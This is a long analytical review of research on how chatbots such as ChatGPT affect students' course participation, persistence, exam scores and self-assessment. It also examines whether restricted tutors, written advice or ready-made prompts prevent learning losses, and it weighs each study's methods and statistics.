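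Nie and colleagues suggest several reasons for the fall in participation. Learning to code may have seemed less worthwhile to students who had just read that a machine could do it, particularly if they hoped to become programmers. The fall was concentrated among people aged 23 to 40, which fits this idea. But among students offered GPT-4, those who had joined the course to get a programming job were only about 1 percentage point less likely to take the exam than the rest. Some students may have distrusted AI or felt discouraged by its skill. Others may have left because they found ChatGPT a better teacher than the course, in which case they participated less without learning less. In a survey after the course, only about 2 percent of students said they had used ChatGPT outside the course, but students who had left were probably the least likely to answer.

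The offer seemed to have the opposite effect in the 16 countries that scored lowest on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and living standards. There, 47 of the 111 students offered GPT-4 took the exam (42 percent), compared with 19 of the other 69 (28 percent). This difference could be due to chance, because the researchers ran 15 statistical tests. If those tests were independent and GPT-4 had no effect, at least one result this strong would appear about half the time. The rise of 15 points also amounts to about 16 extra people taking the exam, and only 16 of the 111 students used GPT-4. Helping those users could explain the rise only if every one of them would otherwise have skipped the exam.

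### Why the exam scores need stronger assumptions

Nie and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4 raised the exam scores of the students who used it by 6.9 points out of 100. This estimate is much less reliable than their finding that participation fell, because more than half of the students did not take the exam and so have no score. The researchers do know whether each of the 5,831 students took the exam, and they chose at random which students to offer GPT-4, so comparing the two groups gives the effect of access on participation.

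Those who did take the exam averaged 87.0 if they had been offered GPT-4 and 86.1 if they hadn't. Since the offer changed how many people came, it may also have changed which people came. The exam-takers' average would rise by 0.9 points without anyone learning more if the students it kept away would have averaged:

(48.4 × 86.1 − 44.1 × 87.0) ÷ 4.3 ≈ 77

Students who skip an optional exam could easily be 9 points weaker than those who take it. Giving every absent student a zero makes GPT-4 look harmful instead, with averages of 38.4 with GPT-4 and 41.7 without it. That comparison is no fairer, because almost none of the absent students would have scored zero.

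The researchers' preferred method predicts each missing score from the student's record, such as earlier attendance and coding experience. It assumes that students with the same records would have scored about the same whether or not they came. If a student stayed away because she was lost by week 5, and nothing in her record showed it, the prediction for her is too high. With these predictions filled in, the estimated effect of access is 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

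The estimated effect on users also depends on the assumption, described earlier, that the offer changed scores only through use of the chatbot. Dividing 0.7 by the 14.2 percent who used it gives about 5 points, while the researchers' calculation gives 6.9. Nie and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, but their participation result gives reason to doubt it. If an email could stop people who never used GPT-4 from doing their homework, it could also have lowered their scores, and the estimate for users would be too low. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 14.1 points, and the result isn't significant after the researchers adjust for their other tests.

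### Two sections of an economics course

Engagement appeared to rise when students could use AI in an ordinary university course. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of an advanced economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst over one semester. Rojas taught both on the same days, with the same slides, homework and exams. He encouraged the 29 students in the afternoon section to use AI tools such as ChatGPT, asked them to disclose their use, and spent half of the first lecture on how to use the tools well. He banned AI for the 28 students in the morning section and advised them on studying without it.

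During lectures, students used a handheld clicker to answer questions on the slides. The AI section scored 82 out of 100 on these questions and the other section 59. The gap shrank to about 17 points after adjustment for earlier grades and background, but was still unlikely to be due to chance. In the end-of-term evaluations, 68 percent of the AI section said they had attended all or almost all classes, compared with 45 percent of the other section. The AI section reported slightly less work outside class, 4.6 hours a week compared with 5.1. The sections didn't clearly differ on two other daily tasks, a worksheet in class and a short question at home.

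Students took the two midterms on paper, without AI, and neither exam showed a clear difference between the sections. After all adjustments, the AI section scored 1.6 points higher on the first and 2.0 points lower on the second. With so few students, the true effect on either exam could be a gain or a loss of several points.

UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports that AI improved students' confidence as well as their engagement, but the evidence on confidence is thin. The survey asked students to rate, from −10 to 10, how much AI harmed or helped their confidence in their *other* courses. The section that used AI gave higher ratings by the end of the semester, but its students may have rated AI more favorably just because their professor encouraged them to use it.

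The study compared one section with AI to one without, so any other difference between them could have caused the results, even if AI had been assigned at random. The sections met at 10 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, and students may find it easier to get to the later one. Rojas and colleagues gave AI to the afternoon section because it usually does slightly worse, which makes a false gain in exam scores less likely but doesn't rule out a false gain in attendance. The difference in reported attendance comes to about six students. Half of the morning students had transferred from another college, compared with a quarter of the afternoon students. Rojas also knew which section had AI and may have taught it with more enthusiasm, or a few talkative students may have made it livelier.

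The researchers also think students in both sections probably used AI for the homework essays, despite the ban in one section. The trial therefore compares encouraging AI with forbidding it, and is weaker evidence about the effects of actually using it.

Rojas's blog post on the trial, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, sums up the result as students doing "the same for less". He also suspects a real benefit that the trial was too small to detect, because the AI section came out ahead on nearly every measure. But all of those measures come from the same two groups of students, so one livelier class could produce the whole pattern. The AI section's final course grades were also slightly lower after adjustment.

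### Persistence after the chatbot is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stick with hard problems, rather than whether they come to class, in three short online experiments with 1,222 American adults. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rather than from a course.

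In the first two experiments, people solved fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The third experiment did the same with practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each problem had a "skip" button, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up. For the reading questions, they also took answering in under five seconds as a sign of giving up. Nobody lost money for skipping or for a wrong answer.

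| Final three problems, without AI | People analyzed | Solved, AI group vs. comparison | Skipped, AI group vs. comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57 vs. 74 percent | 20 vs. 11 percent |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71 vs. 77 percent | 10 vs. 7 percent |
| Reading | 168 | 76 vs. 89 percent | 8 vs. 1 percent |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but anyone with GPT-5 could copy the answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before the practice. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6 points, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

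Skipping explains at most about half of the lost correct answers, and the rest came from problems people tried and got wrong. In the second experiment, people in the AI group skipped 3 more problems in every 100 and solved 6 fewer, so solving every extra problem they skipped would have closed only half the gap. The share is nearly the same in the other two experiments.

While GPT-5 was available, the AI group skipped fewer problems than the comparison group. A researcher who recorded only that period would have reported that AI made people more persistent.

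After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people with access how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of GPT-5 | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65 percent | 13 percent |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76 percent | 5 percent |
| Not used | 37 | 89 percent | 7 percent |
| No access (comparison group) | 277 | 77 percent | 7 percent |

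The people who asked for answers did worst on both measures, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group. The four groups had done about equally well on the test before practice, which makes the comparison somewhat more convincing, but that test had only three easy problems. People who had GPT-5 and ignored it finished 12 points above the comparison group, while the answer-seekers finished 12 points below it. As with the German students who never used their access to ChatGPT, this suggests differences between the people themselves, and the answer-seekers may have differed too.

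Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately after the help was removed. Some participants may just have been annoyed to lose it. Students in an exam also have a much better reason to keep trying than people paid a flat fee of about three dollars.

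### Enjoying the work more

At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much they enjoyed the learning task. The comparison group rated their enjoyment 5.2 out of 10, and access to AI raised the rating by 0.58 points, or 11 percent. A difference this large would appear by chance about 6 times in 100. Access didn't make students feel more skilled or effective.

Students may have enjoyed the task more because they could ask about whatever confused them, or because they had less writing to do. In Contractor and Reyes's economic model, delegation also makes the work more pleasant, so a student who has ChatGPT write her essay could enjoy the assignment more but learn less from it.

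Course evaluations provide broader but less precise evidence. At the large American university described in the previous section, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT's release on how well students said they understood their subjects. Students' reported interest and workload changed, but the researchers can't separate ChatGPT's effects from those of the pandemic.

### Forums, office hours and classmates

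Students with a chatbot have less need to ask other people for help. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, report how often students in a large programming course at Virginia Tech posted on the course forum and came to office hours. Dividing their totals by enrollment gives:

| Semester | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
|---|---|---|
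| Spring 2023 | 1.9 | not available |
| Fall 2023 | 2.0 | not available |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Fall 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Fall 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Forum posts in one course fell by more than half within a year. Chatbots are an obvious explanation, but posting was still steady a year after ChatGPT's release, and the course had no comparison group. Visits to office hours partly recovered in fall 2025, when instructors first allowed chatbots. But that semester they also let students retake tests, and students had to come to office hours to review their first attempt. Some of the extra visits were probably for these reviews.

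Similar declines occurred in other courses. *Oversight in Action* (2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant in an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley, where students posted less on the forum and finished their homework faster. In *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024), an instructor recalls that visits to his online office hours fell from about six a week in 2022 to about three a quarter in 2023, and that he eventually stopped logging in without anyone seeming to notice.

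Some of this loss may be harmless, since a student who has a chatbot explain a syntax error doesn't need to post about it. Students interviewed for *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) were reluctant to burden classmates with frequent questions, so they may now ask a chatbot questions they would never have asked a person.

But students can also lose help they valued. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that help between classmates now often passed through a chatbot. One student would put a friend's question into ChatGPT and send back the reply, and the friend would thank her. When another, who avoided AI herself, asked friends for a hint, they sent her code from ChatGPT. Some students felt isolated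 or less motivated, and missed working through hard assignments with friends. Interviews with 17 volunteers can't show how common this is, but they suggest that chatbots can change a course even for students who don't use them.

### Whether engagement can stand in for learning

Attendance and clicks are much easier to collect than scores on unassisted tests, but a large trial of purpose-built tools suggests that engagement can't stand in for learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed themselves, such as simulated business clients and coaches that answered questions with questions. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and covered about 7,200 students. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD, while engagement changed by −0.07 SD, with a margin of error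 from −0.35 to 0.20.

These results are limited evidence about ordinary chatbots, but they show that a sizable gain in learning can come without a detectable rise in engagement. Engagement is also hard to measure. Li and colleagues had to use whatever each course recorded, which was attendance in some and homework completion or time online in others. If the tools brought more students to class but let them finish their homework sooner, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

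A teacher who allows ChatGPT therefore can't use fuller lectures, happier students or shorter homework times to judge whether students are learning more or less. She needs to test them without ChatGPT. Dropping out is different, because a student who leaves a course can't learn anything more from it. In a voluntary course such as Code in Place, a fall in participation is harmful in itself unless the students who left are learning the material somewhere else.

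## Which students rely on chatbots most, and whether they can tell what they have learned

A teacher who can't often test students without ChatGPT may want to know which of them to worry about. The heaviest users don't necessarily lose the most learning, because some of them may have learned little from their homework even before they had a chatbot.

### Who uses chatbots

Most figures on who uses chatbots come from surveys. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), which analyzes computer logs from a distance university with 77,543 students, criticizes two earlier studies for relying on students' own reports. One surveyed 5,894 students in Sweden and found differences by gender, academic level and subject. The other surveyed 363 students at an American public university and found more use among students in later years, non-native English speakers and students of Asian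 descent. Some of these differences may arise because some groups were more willing to admit using chatbots. At Middlebury, about two in five of the students who had ChatGPT draft text didn't report it.

In the Chinese county, students also reported their own use, but Strömberg and colleagues could link their answers to school records. Use differed little by sex or earlier exam scores. By June 2025, 82 percent of boys and 80 percent of girls had started using AI. Compared with students whose earlier scores were in the bottom third, those in the middle third were 3 percentage points less likely to have started, and those in the top third were 3 points more likely. Among students who used AI, those in the top third had also started two or three months earlier than those in the bottom third. Use varied more with family income, but didn't rise steadily with it. Students from families earning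 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 points more likely to use AI than those from the poorest families, while those from families earning over 30,000 yuan were only 7 points more likely.

Contractor and Reyes's earlier survey of 515 Middlebury students, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), found larger differences between men and women on specific tasks. Men were 16 percentage points more likely than women to use AI for finding information and 12 points more likely to use it for summarizing texts.

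In their later experiment, Contractor and Reyes used account logs to see which students used ChatGPT when allowed to. They found no clear link between use and college grades, but with only about 100 students in the group, they could have missed a moderate one. In the proof course at Carnegie Mellon, which also kept logs, less confident students sent the chatbot more messages. Confidence may therefore predict how much a student uses a chatbot better than grades do.

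### Who lost most in the Chinese county

The Chinese study is large enough to estimate losses separately for different groups of students. The table shows the fall in monthly exam scores six to ten months after students started using AI, as a percentage of the average score before anyone started using it.

| Students compared | Larger loss | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|
| By exam score in September 2022 | Top third: 24 | Bottom third: 16 |
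| By school level | Lower secondary: 24 | Upper secondary: 17 |
| By sex | Boys: 21.6 | Girls: 18.4 |
| By reported weekly use | Five hours or more: 30 | Up to one hour: 5 |

The entrance exams show a similar difference between students with high and low earlier scores. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, the top third lost 18 percent and the bottom third lost 11 percent.

It may seem odd that the best students lost most, since they had the least need for help. One explanation is that they had been learning more from their homework. But the way Strömberg and colleagues report losses also makes the difference look larger, because they divide every group's loss by the same overall average. If scores follow a bell curve around 100 with an SD of 15, the top third averages about 116 and the bottom third about 84. As a share of each group's own score, the losses are:

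- top third: 24 ÷ 116 ≈ 21 percent
- bottom third: 16 ÷ 84 ≈ 19 percent

This calculation probably makes the losses look too similar, because some students reached the top third by luck and would have scored closer to 100 later. Still, much of the difference could be because strong students had more points to lose.

They started three months earlier, but that would account for only about 1 of the 8 points. The average loss shrank by about 9 points between early 2023 and June 2025, or roughly a third of a point a month.

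The 8-point difference is about 0.5 standard deviations, so AI use considerably narrowed the gap between strong and weak students. The gap narrowed because the strongest students' scores fell the most.

Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and used AI more sparingly, which is a simpler explanation for the difference between school levels.

### Whether hours of use cause the loss

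Students chose their own hours, and that choice may reflect how they were already doing, so a loss of 30 percent for heavy users and 5 percent for light users does not establish that each extra hour does harm. A student who loses interest in school may hand over more homework to the chatbot and also stop listening in class. That student's marks would fall further than a light user's even if the extra chatbot use had no effect.

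The study's difference-in-differences method can't correct for a change like this one. The researchers also asked about hours only once, in June 2025, when many students' marks had already fallen. Some may have become heavy users because they were behind.

After students started using AI, their main homework took roughly five or six hours a week. Those who reported using a chatbot for five hours or more must have used it for most of that time, or for other things too. They plausibly lost more than students who used it for under an hour, but the table doesn't show how much a heavy user would regain by cutting down.

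The same doubt applies to the difference between boys and girls. Strömberg and colleagues multiplied the share of each sex at each level of use by the loss at that level and added the results, which gave an expected loss of 21.3 percent for boys and 18.6 percent for girls. Reported hours therefore account for 2.7 points of the 3.2-point gap between boys and girls. The researchers found little sign that boys delegated their homework more than girls did. But if long hours are partly a sign that a student has stopped trying, boys may have lost more because more of them had stopped trying.

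### Strong and weak students in other studies

The Turkish experiment provides weak evidence that strong students lose more from using a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by 6.8 points out of 100 among students with above-average earlier grades and by 4.2 points among the others, but Bastani and colleagues found that this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment's closest comparison of richer and poorer families is between students with and without a private tutor. Those with a tutor lost 4.8 points and those without lost 6.5, which was not a clear difference either.

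During practice, however, the chatbot helped weaker students more, raising their scores by 17.8 points and those of stronger students by 10.1. The spread of exam scores barely changed, so a teacher who looked only at the practice sheets would have wrongly thought that the weaker students were catching up.

Other studies have found conflicting results. In the German accounting course, the gap between AI users and non-users was nearly twice as large among students with good school grades, as the Chinese results would suggest. But in the German programming experiment, students who already knew some of the material gained more from access, and in Berlin the weaker students gained at least as much as the stronger ones. At Middlebury, access raised the share of students who got at least three of the five questions right on the first test by 10.6 percentage points, but changed the shares with the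 lowest and highest scores much less.

Most of these experiments were too small to settle the question. If ChatGPT's effect differs between two halves of a class by as much as the overall effect, researchers need about four times as many students to detect that difference as to detect the overall effect. So far, no consistent pattern would let a teacher predict from a student's grades whether ChatGPT will harm her.

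### What students believed they had learned

Students in any group could change how they work if they noticed they were learning less. The Turkish experiment is the usual evidence that they don't notice. After each exam, students rated how much they had learned in the session and how well they had done on the exam. Those who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than the textbook classes, but their ratings were not clearly lower.

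The survey asked students about their own learning and performance. It did not ask whether ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, although The Hechinger Report writes that they did not think it had. Students had no way of knowing how they would have done with a textbook. The middle options for exam performance were "above average", "average" and "below average", so if a whole class did worse, a student in the middle of it could still reasonably call herself average.

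The survey was also too imprecise to show that students failed to notice the loss. Based on the researchers' estimates for earlier grades, a student whose average the year before was 4 points lower than a classmate's typically scored about 5.4 points lower on the exam, the same as the estimated loss from the ordinary chatbot. Such a student also rated her exam performance about 0.10 lower on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. As a rough guide, if students with the ordinary chatbot had noticed their whole loss, their ratings should have fallen by about that much. Their ratings fell by 0.02, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.13, which is consistent with students noticing either none of the loss or all of it.

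The evidence for overconfidence is stronger for the tutor that withheld answers. Its users rated their exam performance 0.13 higher than the textbook classes rated theirs, a gap one would expect if they had scored about 7 points higher, but they scored 0.4 points lower. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* says that even high achievers were too optimistic about their learning, but the 2024 paper gives survey results only for each group as a whole.

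Students' beliefs about their own gains may also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to learning. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), men in the humanities and social sciences reported larger gains from AI than women in independent thinking, creativity and motivation, but men and women reported almost the same gains in academic performance. The paper attributes the difference to confidence and ways of using AI, not to capacity to learn.

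### Expected and measured gains at Middlebury

Contractor and Reyes asked students what difference ChatGPT had made. After the test in the second session, each student estimated how many of the ten questions she had answered correctly and how many she would have answered correctly in the other group. Students also made both estimates for their classmates.

| | Expected gain for themselves | Expected gain for others |
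|---|---|---|
| Students without access | 25.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Students with access | 3.0 points | 11.2 points |

The measured gain was 3.9 points. Students without access to AI expected a gain more than six times as large, while the average estimate among students with access was close to the measured one. Contractor and Reyes conclude that students' beliefs become more accurate once they have access.

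That is possible, but the two groups answered different questions. Students without ChatGPT had to imagine having it, and some may have imagined using it during the test, which would fit with more of them expecting a gain of five questions or more. Students with ChatGPT had to imagine doing without it, and may have preferred to credit themselves for their answers. They thought ChatGPT had helped other students almost four times as much as it had helped them, so they hadn't simply learned that its effect was small.

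Both groups underestimated their scores, guessing that they had answered about 37 or 38 percent of the questions correctly when the true average was 51 percent. A student who thinks a chatbot helps her more than it does can still underestimate what she knows.

An earlier question at Middlebury gives better evidence that students can't see the chatbot's effect. Just before the first test, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. In the group without ChatGPT, the average rating had risen by 3.23 points during the session, while test scores rose by 25.7 points. If ratings had kept pace with the extra 7.2 points scored by students with access, their ratings should have been higher by:

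3.23 × 7.2 ÷ 25.7 ≈ 0.9 points

Students with access rated themselves 0.1 points lower than those without, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.3. Even if cheating on the test produced half of the extra gain, they should have rated themselves about 0.45 points higher, still outside that range. So these students learned more without feeling that they knew more. If students can miss a gain of this size, they can probably miss an equal loss.

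### Why easy work can feel like learning

Psychologists think students misjudge their learning because people can't directly observe how much they will remember, so they judge partly by how smoothly the work is going. A student who easily follows a clear solution from ChatGPT may think she could produce it herself. Struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn, even when she is learning from the struggle.

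The best evidence that students misjudge their learning comes from studies without chatbots. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, students who reread a passage were more confident than those who tested themselves, but remembered less a week later. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and coauthors, in which students took the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning less. In the German programming experiment, students with a chatbot also overrated their progress.

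None of the chatbot experiments tests this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to make the chatbot's help feel easier or harder without changing what students learn from it, then ask them how much they had learned. The Middlebury results also don't fit a simple version of the explanation, because students with ChatGPT enjoyed the work more but didn't rate their knowledge any higher.

In ordinary schooling, good homework marks can make the misjudgment worse. Among students in the Chinese county who hadn't started using AI, those with better homework marks also did better in exams. But among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks tended to do worse in exams. A student who judged her understanding by her homework marks would have been reassured while falling behind.

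Students would still have seen their exam marks fall, but Strömberg and colleagues suggest that they and their parents may not have blamed AI because the decline took about six months. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask students why they thought their marks had fallen.

### Knowing the risk and using the chatbot anyway

Many students understand the general risk. At the end of the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked them how AI affects learning in college. Of those who described any effect, 69 percent named both a benefit and a harm. Forty-three percent of the answers mentioned using AI as a shortcut, and 40 percent mentioned explanations or tutoring. More than half said the effect depends on how students use it.

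Knowing this may not be enough to change what they do. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 members of chess clubs trained for three months with a purpose-built AI tutor. Some received only automatic tips, while others could also get help on request, including the best next move. Those who could ask for help did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four turns. Their play improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for those who had only the automatic tips.

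In interviews afterwards, players said they had known that asking for help too often would hurt their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. This may have been clearer to them in hindsight than during a difficult game. Strong players overused the help too, and those who played mainly for enjoyment were only somewhat more restrained. A chess tutor isn't an ordinary chatbot, but a student with a hard problem set due in the morning has at least as much reason to ask for the answer.

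## Whether guidance or restrictions prevent the losses

If students learn less only because a chatbot does their work, the loss should disappear when the chatbot is set up not to do it or when students learn to ask for other kinds of help. Some of the loss should remain if chatbots also harm learning in other ways, for instance by making students impatient with hard problems. Students who choose to use chatbots differently may also differ in other ways that affect learning, so researchers randomly assign students to get a restricted chatbot, or advice on using an ordinary one, and then test everyone without a chatbot.

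A full test needs three groups: students with no chatbot, students with an ordinary chatbot, and students whose chatbot use is guided or restricted. If the ordinary chatbot doesn't lower scores, there is no loss to prevent, and the experiment can only show whether guidance helps.

### Two hundred words of instructions

*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (January 2026), a working paper by Li, Liu and Ye, studied 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. Some practiced with a search engine, some with standard ChatGPT running GPT-4, and some with the same model plus a set of instructions. They then took an exam on paper without any tools. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than students with the search engine, but 4.18 points lower on the exam. The loss was 7.7 points on questions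 where students choose from listed answers, such as multiple choice.

The added instructions, about 200 words long, told the chatbot to help students break the problem down, supply the background knowledge they needed, and let them reach the final answer themselves rather than giving it to them. Students with this version scored 9.23 points above the search-engine group on the exam and 13.41 points above the students with standard ChatGPT. The benefit remained in an assessment some weeks later.

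Li, Liu and Ye changed only the instructions, so more accurate information can't explain their result. That makes it better evidence against handing out answers than the Turkish experiment, where the tutor withheld answers but also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes.

Students with the restricted version spent about a minute and a half on each practice problem, compared with about a minute for those with standard ChatGPT. Each extra minute with the restricted version went with 4.3 more exam points, while extra time with standard ChatGPT went with no gain. Even if the extra time caused that improvement, it would explain only a small part of the gap between the two groups:

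0.49 minutes × 4.3 points ≈ 2.1 of the 13.4 points

Most of the difference must therefore come from how students spent their time. Those with the restricted version asked follow-up questions more often and submitted answers worded less like the chatbot's.

The students did about 13 practice problems each, and the exam questions matched them in topic, difficulty and format, so the figures don't measure changes in a course grade. The restricted version also helped students much more if they were familiar with the course. Its advantage grew by 6.6 points with each step on the researchers' familiarity scale, perhaps because a student who doesn't know what a hypothesis test is for can't take the next step even with a good hint. This result supports the advice in Microsoft's review of the research (2025) against introducing AI before students have mastered the basics of a subject.

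### A hint-giving tutor in Munich

Withholding answers doesn't always raise scores. In Turkey, students with the tutor did about as well on the exam as the textbook classes. Patrick Bassner's team in Munich found much the same when they gave beginning programmers 90 minutes for a Java exercise. Some students had ChatGPT, some had Iris, a tutor that gives hints but no full solutions, and some had only ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the web-only group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that on a supervised knowledge test without AI, the ChatGPT group improved by 0.01 SD less than the web-only group, and the Iris group by 0.07 SD less.

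ChatGPT users learned about as much as everyone else, so the test results don't support the Technical University of Munich's warning that unrestricted ChatGPT leads students into a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress hides weaker learning. The better argument for Iris is that, unlike ChatGPT, it raised students' intrinsic motivation (their interest in the work for its own sake).

The experiment could have missed a modest loss, though. With about 90 students per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 SD either way, which is larger than the loss in Turkey. The analysis also included only 275 of the 452 students randomly assigned, and dropping so many can make the groups less alike.

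### Advice addressed to the students

Teachers usually can't change how ChatGPT behaves, but they can tell students how to use it. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) tested such guidance with 572 students at the University of Nottingham. The students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, an invented language, and then about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could only browse the web, another could use ChatGPT freely, and a third had ChatGPT along with brief written advice on using it to learn.

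Neither ChatGPT group did clearly better or worse than the browsing group on the 15-question exam. Students with free access scored 0.04 SD higher, and those who also got the advice scored 0.12 SD lower, a difference of less than a quarter of a question.

Students who pasted more practice questions into ChatGPT got through more of them but did worse on the exam. If pasting caused the lower scores, advice that led students to paste less should have raised them. Perhaps the students who pasted most would have done badly anyway, or the advice did little to change how students worked in those 20 minutes. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from the advice, but they also pasted least and so may have needed it least.

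Hou and coauthors (2026) got a very different result with 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Students who used an AI assistant with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher on an unassisted test than students who had only the lecture slides. Students who used the assistant without the prompts scored 0.09 SD higher than the slides-only group. Each group had only about 32 students, so the margin of error is around 0.5 SD, and the experiment should be repeated before teachers count on a gain as large as 0.86 SD.

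| Experiment | Data and model | How researchers steered use | Ordinary chatbot vs. none | Steered use vs. none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 2023, GPT-4 | Tutor withheld answers | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Li, Liu and Ye | Published 2026, GPT-4 | Chatbot withheld answers | −4.2 points | +9.2 points |
| Bassner's team | Published 2026, ChatGPT and Iris | Tutor gave hints | −0.01 SD | −0.07 SD |
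| Franco and colleagues | Published 2026, ChatGPT | Written advice | 0.04 SD | −0.12 SD |
| Hou and coauthors | Published 2026, AI assistant | Structured prompts | 0.09 SD | 0.86 SD |

In both experiments where the ordinary chatbot lowered scores, a chatbot that withheld answers removed the loss. The two experiments that tested advice or prompts found no loss from the ordinary chatbot, so they can't show whether either measure would prevent one.

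A small study in Tehran suggests that students follow such advice only in part, even when trained to. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, gave two groups in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics the same chatbot, running GPT-4o mini. They trained one group to ask for reasoning and hints, practice actively and check the chatbot's answers, and sent it weekly reminders. Three raters read the students' conversations and counted how many of six rules each had followed. The trained students followed 3.2 rules on average and the untrained students 2.4. Only about a quarter of the trained students' sessions included active practice, such as asking the chatbot for a quiz.

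Students who followed the rules tended to do better on quizzes without AI. But before comparing scores, Amanlou and colleagues moved four students between groups to match how they had actually used the chatbot. This reintroduces selection bias, since students who follow the rules may do better on quizzes anyway. The final analysis included only 37 students.

### Ready-made prompts before a final exam

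Written guidance worked better in Chile, where students were given prompts they could copy into the chatbot. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomized trials from the second half of 2025 in an econometrics course at a selective university. The students had a version of ChatGPT to which Gallegos had added ten semesters of notes, problem sets and exams with solutions.

Before the midterm, a third of the students got three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51 percent, but midterm scores rose by only 0.05 SD, which could easily be due to chance. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* reports Gallegos's explanation that many students may have seen the assistant as just another study aid.

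Before the final exam, a new random half of the students got three emails with prompts to paste into the assistant. One prompt was an instruction to act as a tutor, ask diagnostic questions and guide the student one step at a time, with the line "Do not give me the final answer." Another was a request for five practice questions without solutions, and for corrections to the student's attempts. The last was a request to solve a problem and then look for mistakes in the solution.

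Students who got these emails scored 3.5 points higher on the final exam than the others, who averaged 54.2 out of 100. This gain of 0.22 SD was unlikely to be due to chance. The pass rate rose by 13 percentage points, from 65 percent. Thirty-five percent of the comparison group had also seen the advice, often through friends, so the effect on a student who read it because of the emails was probably larger. Gallegos estimates it at 0.39 SD.

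Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than getting students to use the tool. The trials give some support for this but don't establish it. The two effects differ by 0.17 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.3. The guidance emails also increased use of the assistant by 11 points, just as the encouragement had, so the second trial changed both how many students used it and how they used it.

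It is also unclear that the gain came from a new way of studying. The share of students who said they used the assistant largely as a tutor rose by about 10 points, from 62 percent. If only the students who changed their habits had benefited, each of them would have gained:

3.5 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 34 points

No study technique does that in two days, so the emails must also have helped students who already used the assistant as a tutor, or who never did. Those students may have practised more. But the emails came from the course coordinators and named topics, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the probit and logit models. A student who read them two days before the final exam could reasonably have taken them as a hint about what to revise.

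Among the students with separate marks for open and multiple-choice questions, scores rose by 5 points on open questions and hardly at all on multiple choice. Gallegos thinks this is because the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The difference fits that explanation, but the hint could also explain it if the topics it covered came up in the open questions.

Since 95 percent of the comparison group used some AI tool to study, the trial also can't show whether the prompts reversed a loss caused by AI use or added a gain where AI use had caused no loss.

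### Why advice can fail where a restriction works

Students who are given advice must still decide whether to follow it on every problem, and knowing what would help them learn may not be enough, as with the chess players who kept asking for the best move. A restriction removes that decision, and students in Turkey who couldn't get solutions from the tutor began typing in their own attempts. Students in a German laboratory also asked for fewer solutions when the software accidentally blocked pasting.

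The prompts in Chile fall somewhere between the two. A student who pastes in an instruction to withhold the answer makes that choice once, in advance, and the chatbot then applies it to each problem. She can still ask for the solution, but she has to go back on her own request. The Nottingham students also got written advice, but they used it in a single laboratory session, whereas the Chilean students were preparing for an exam that helped decide whether they could continue their degree.

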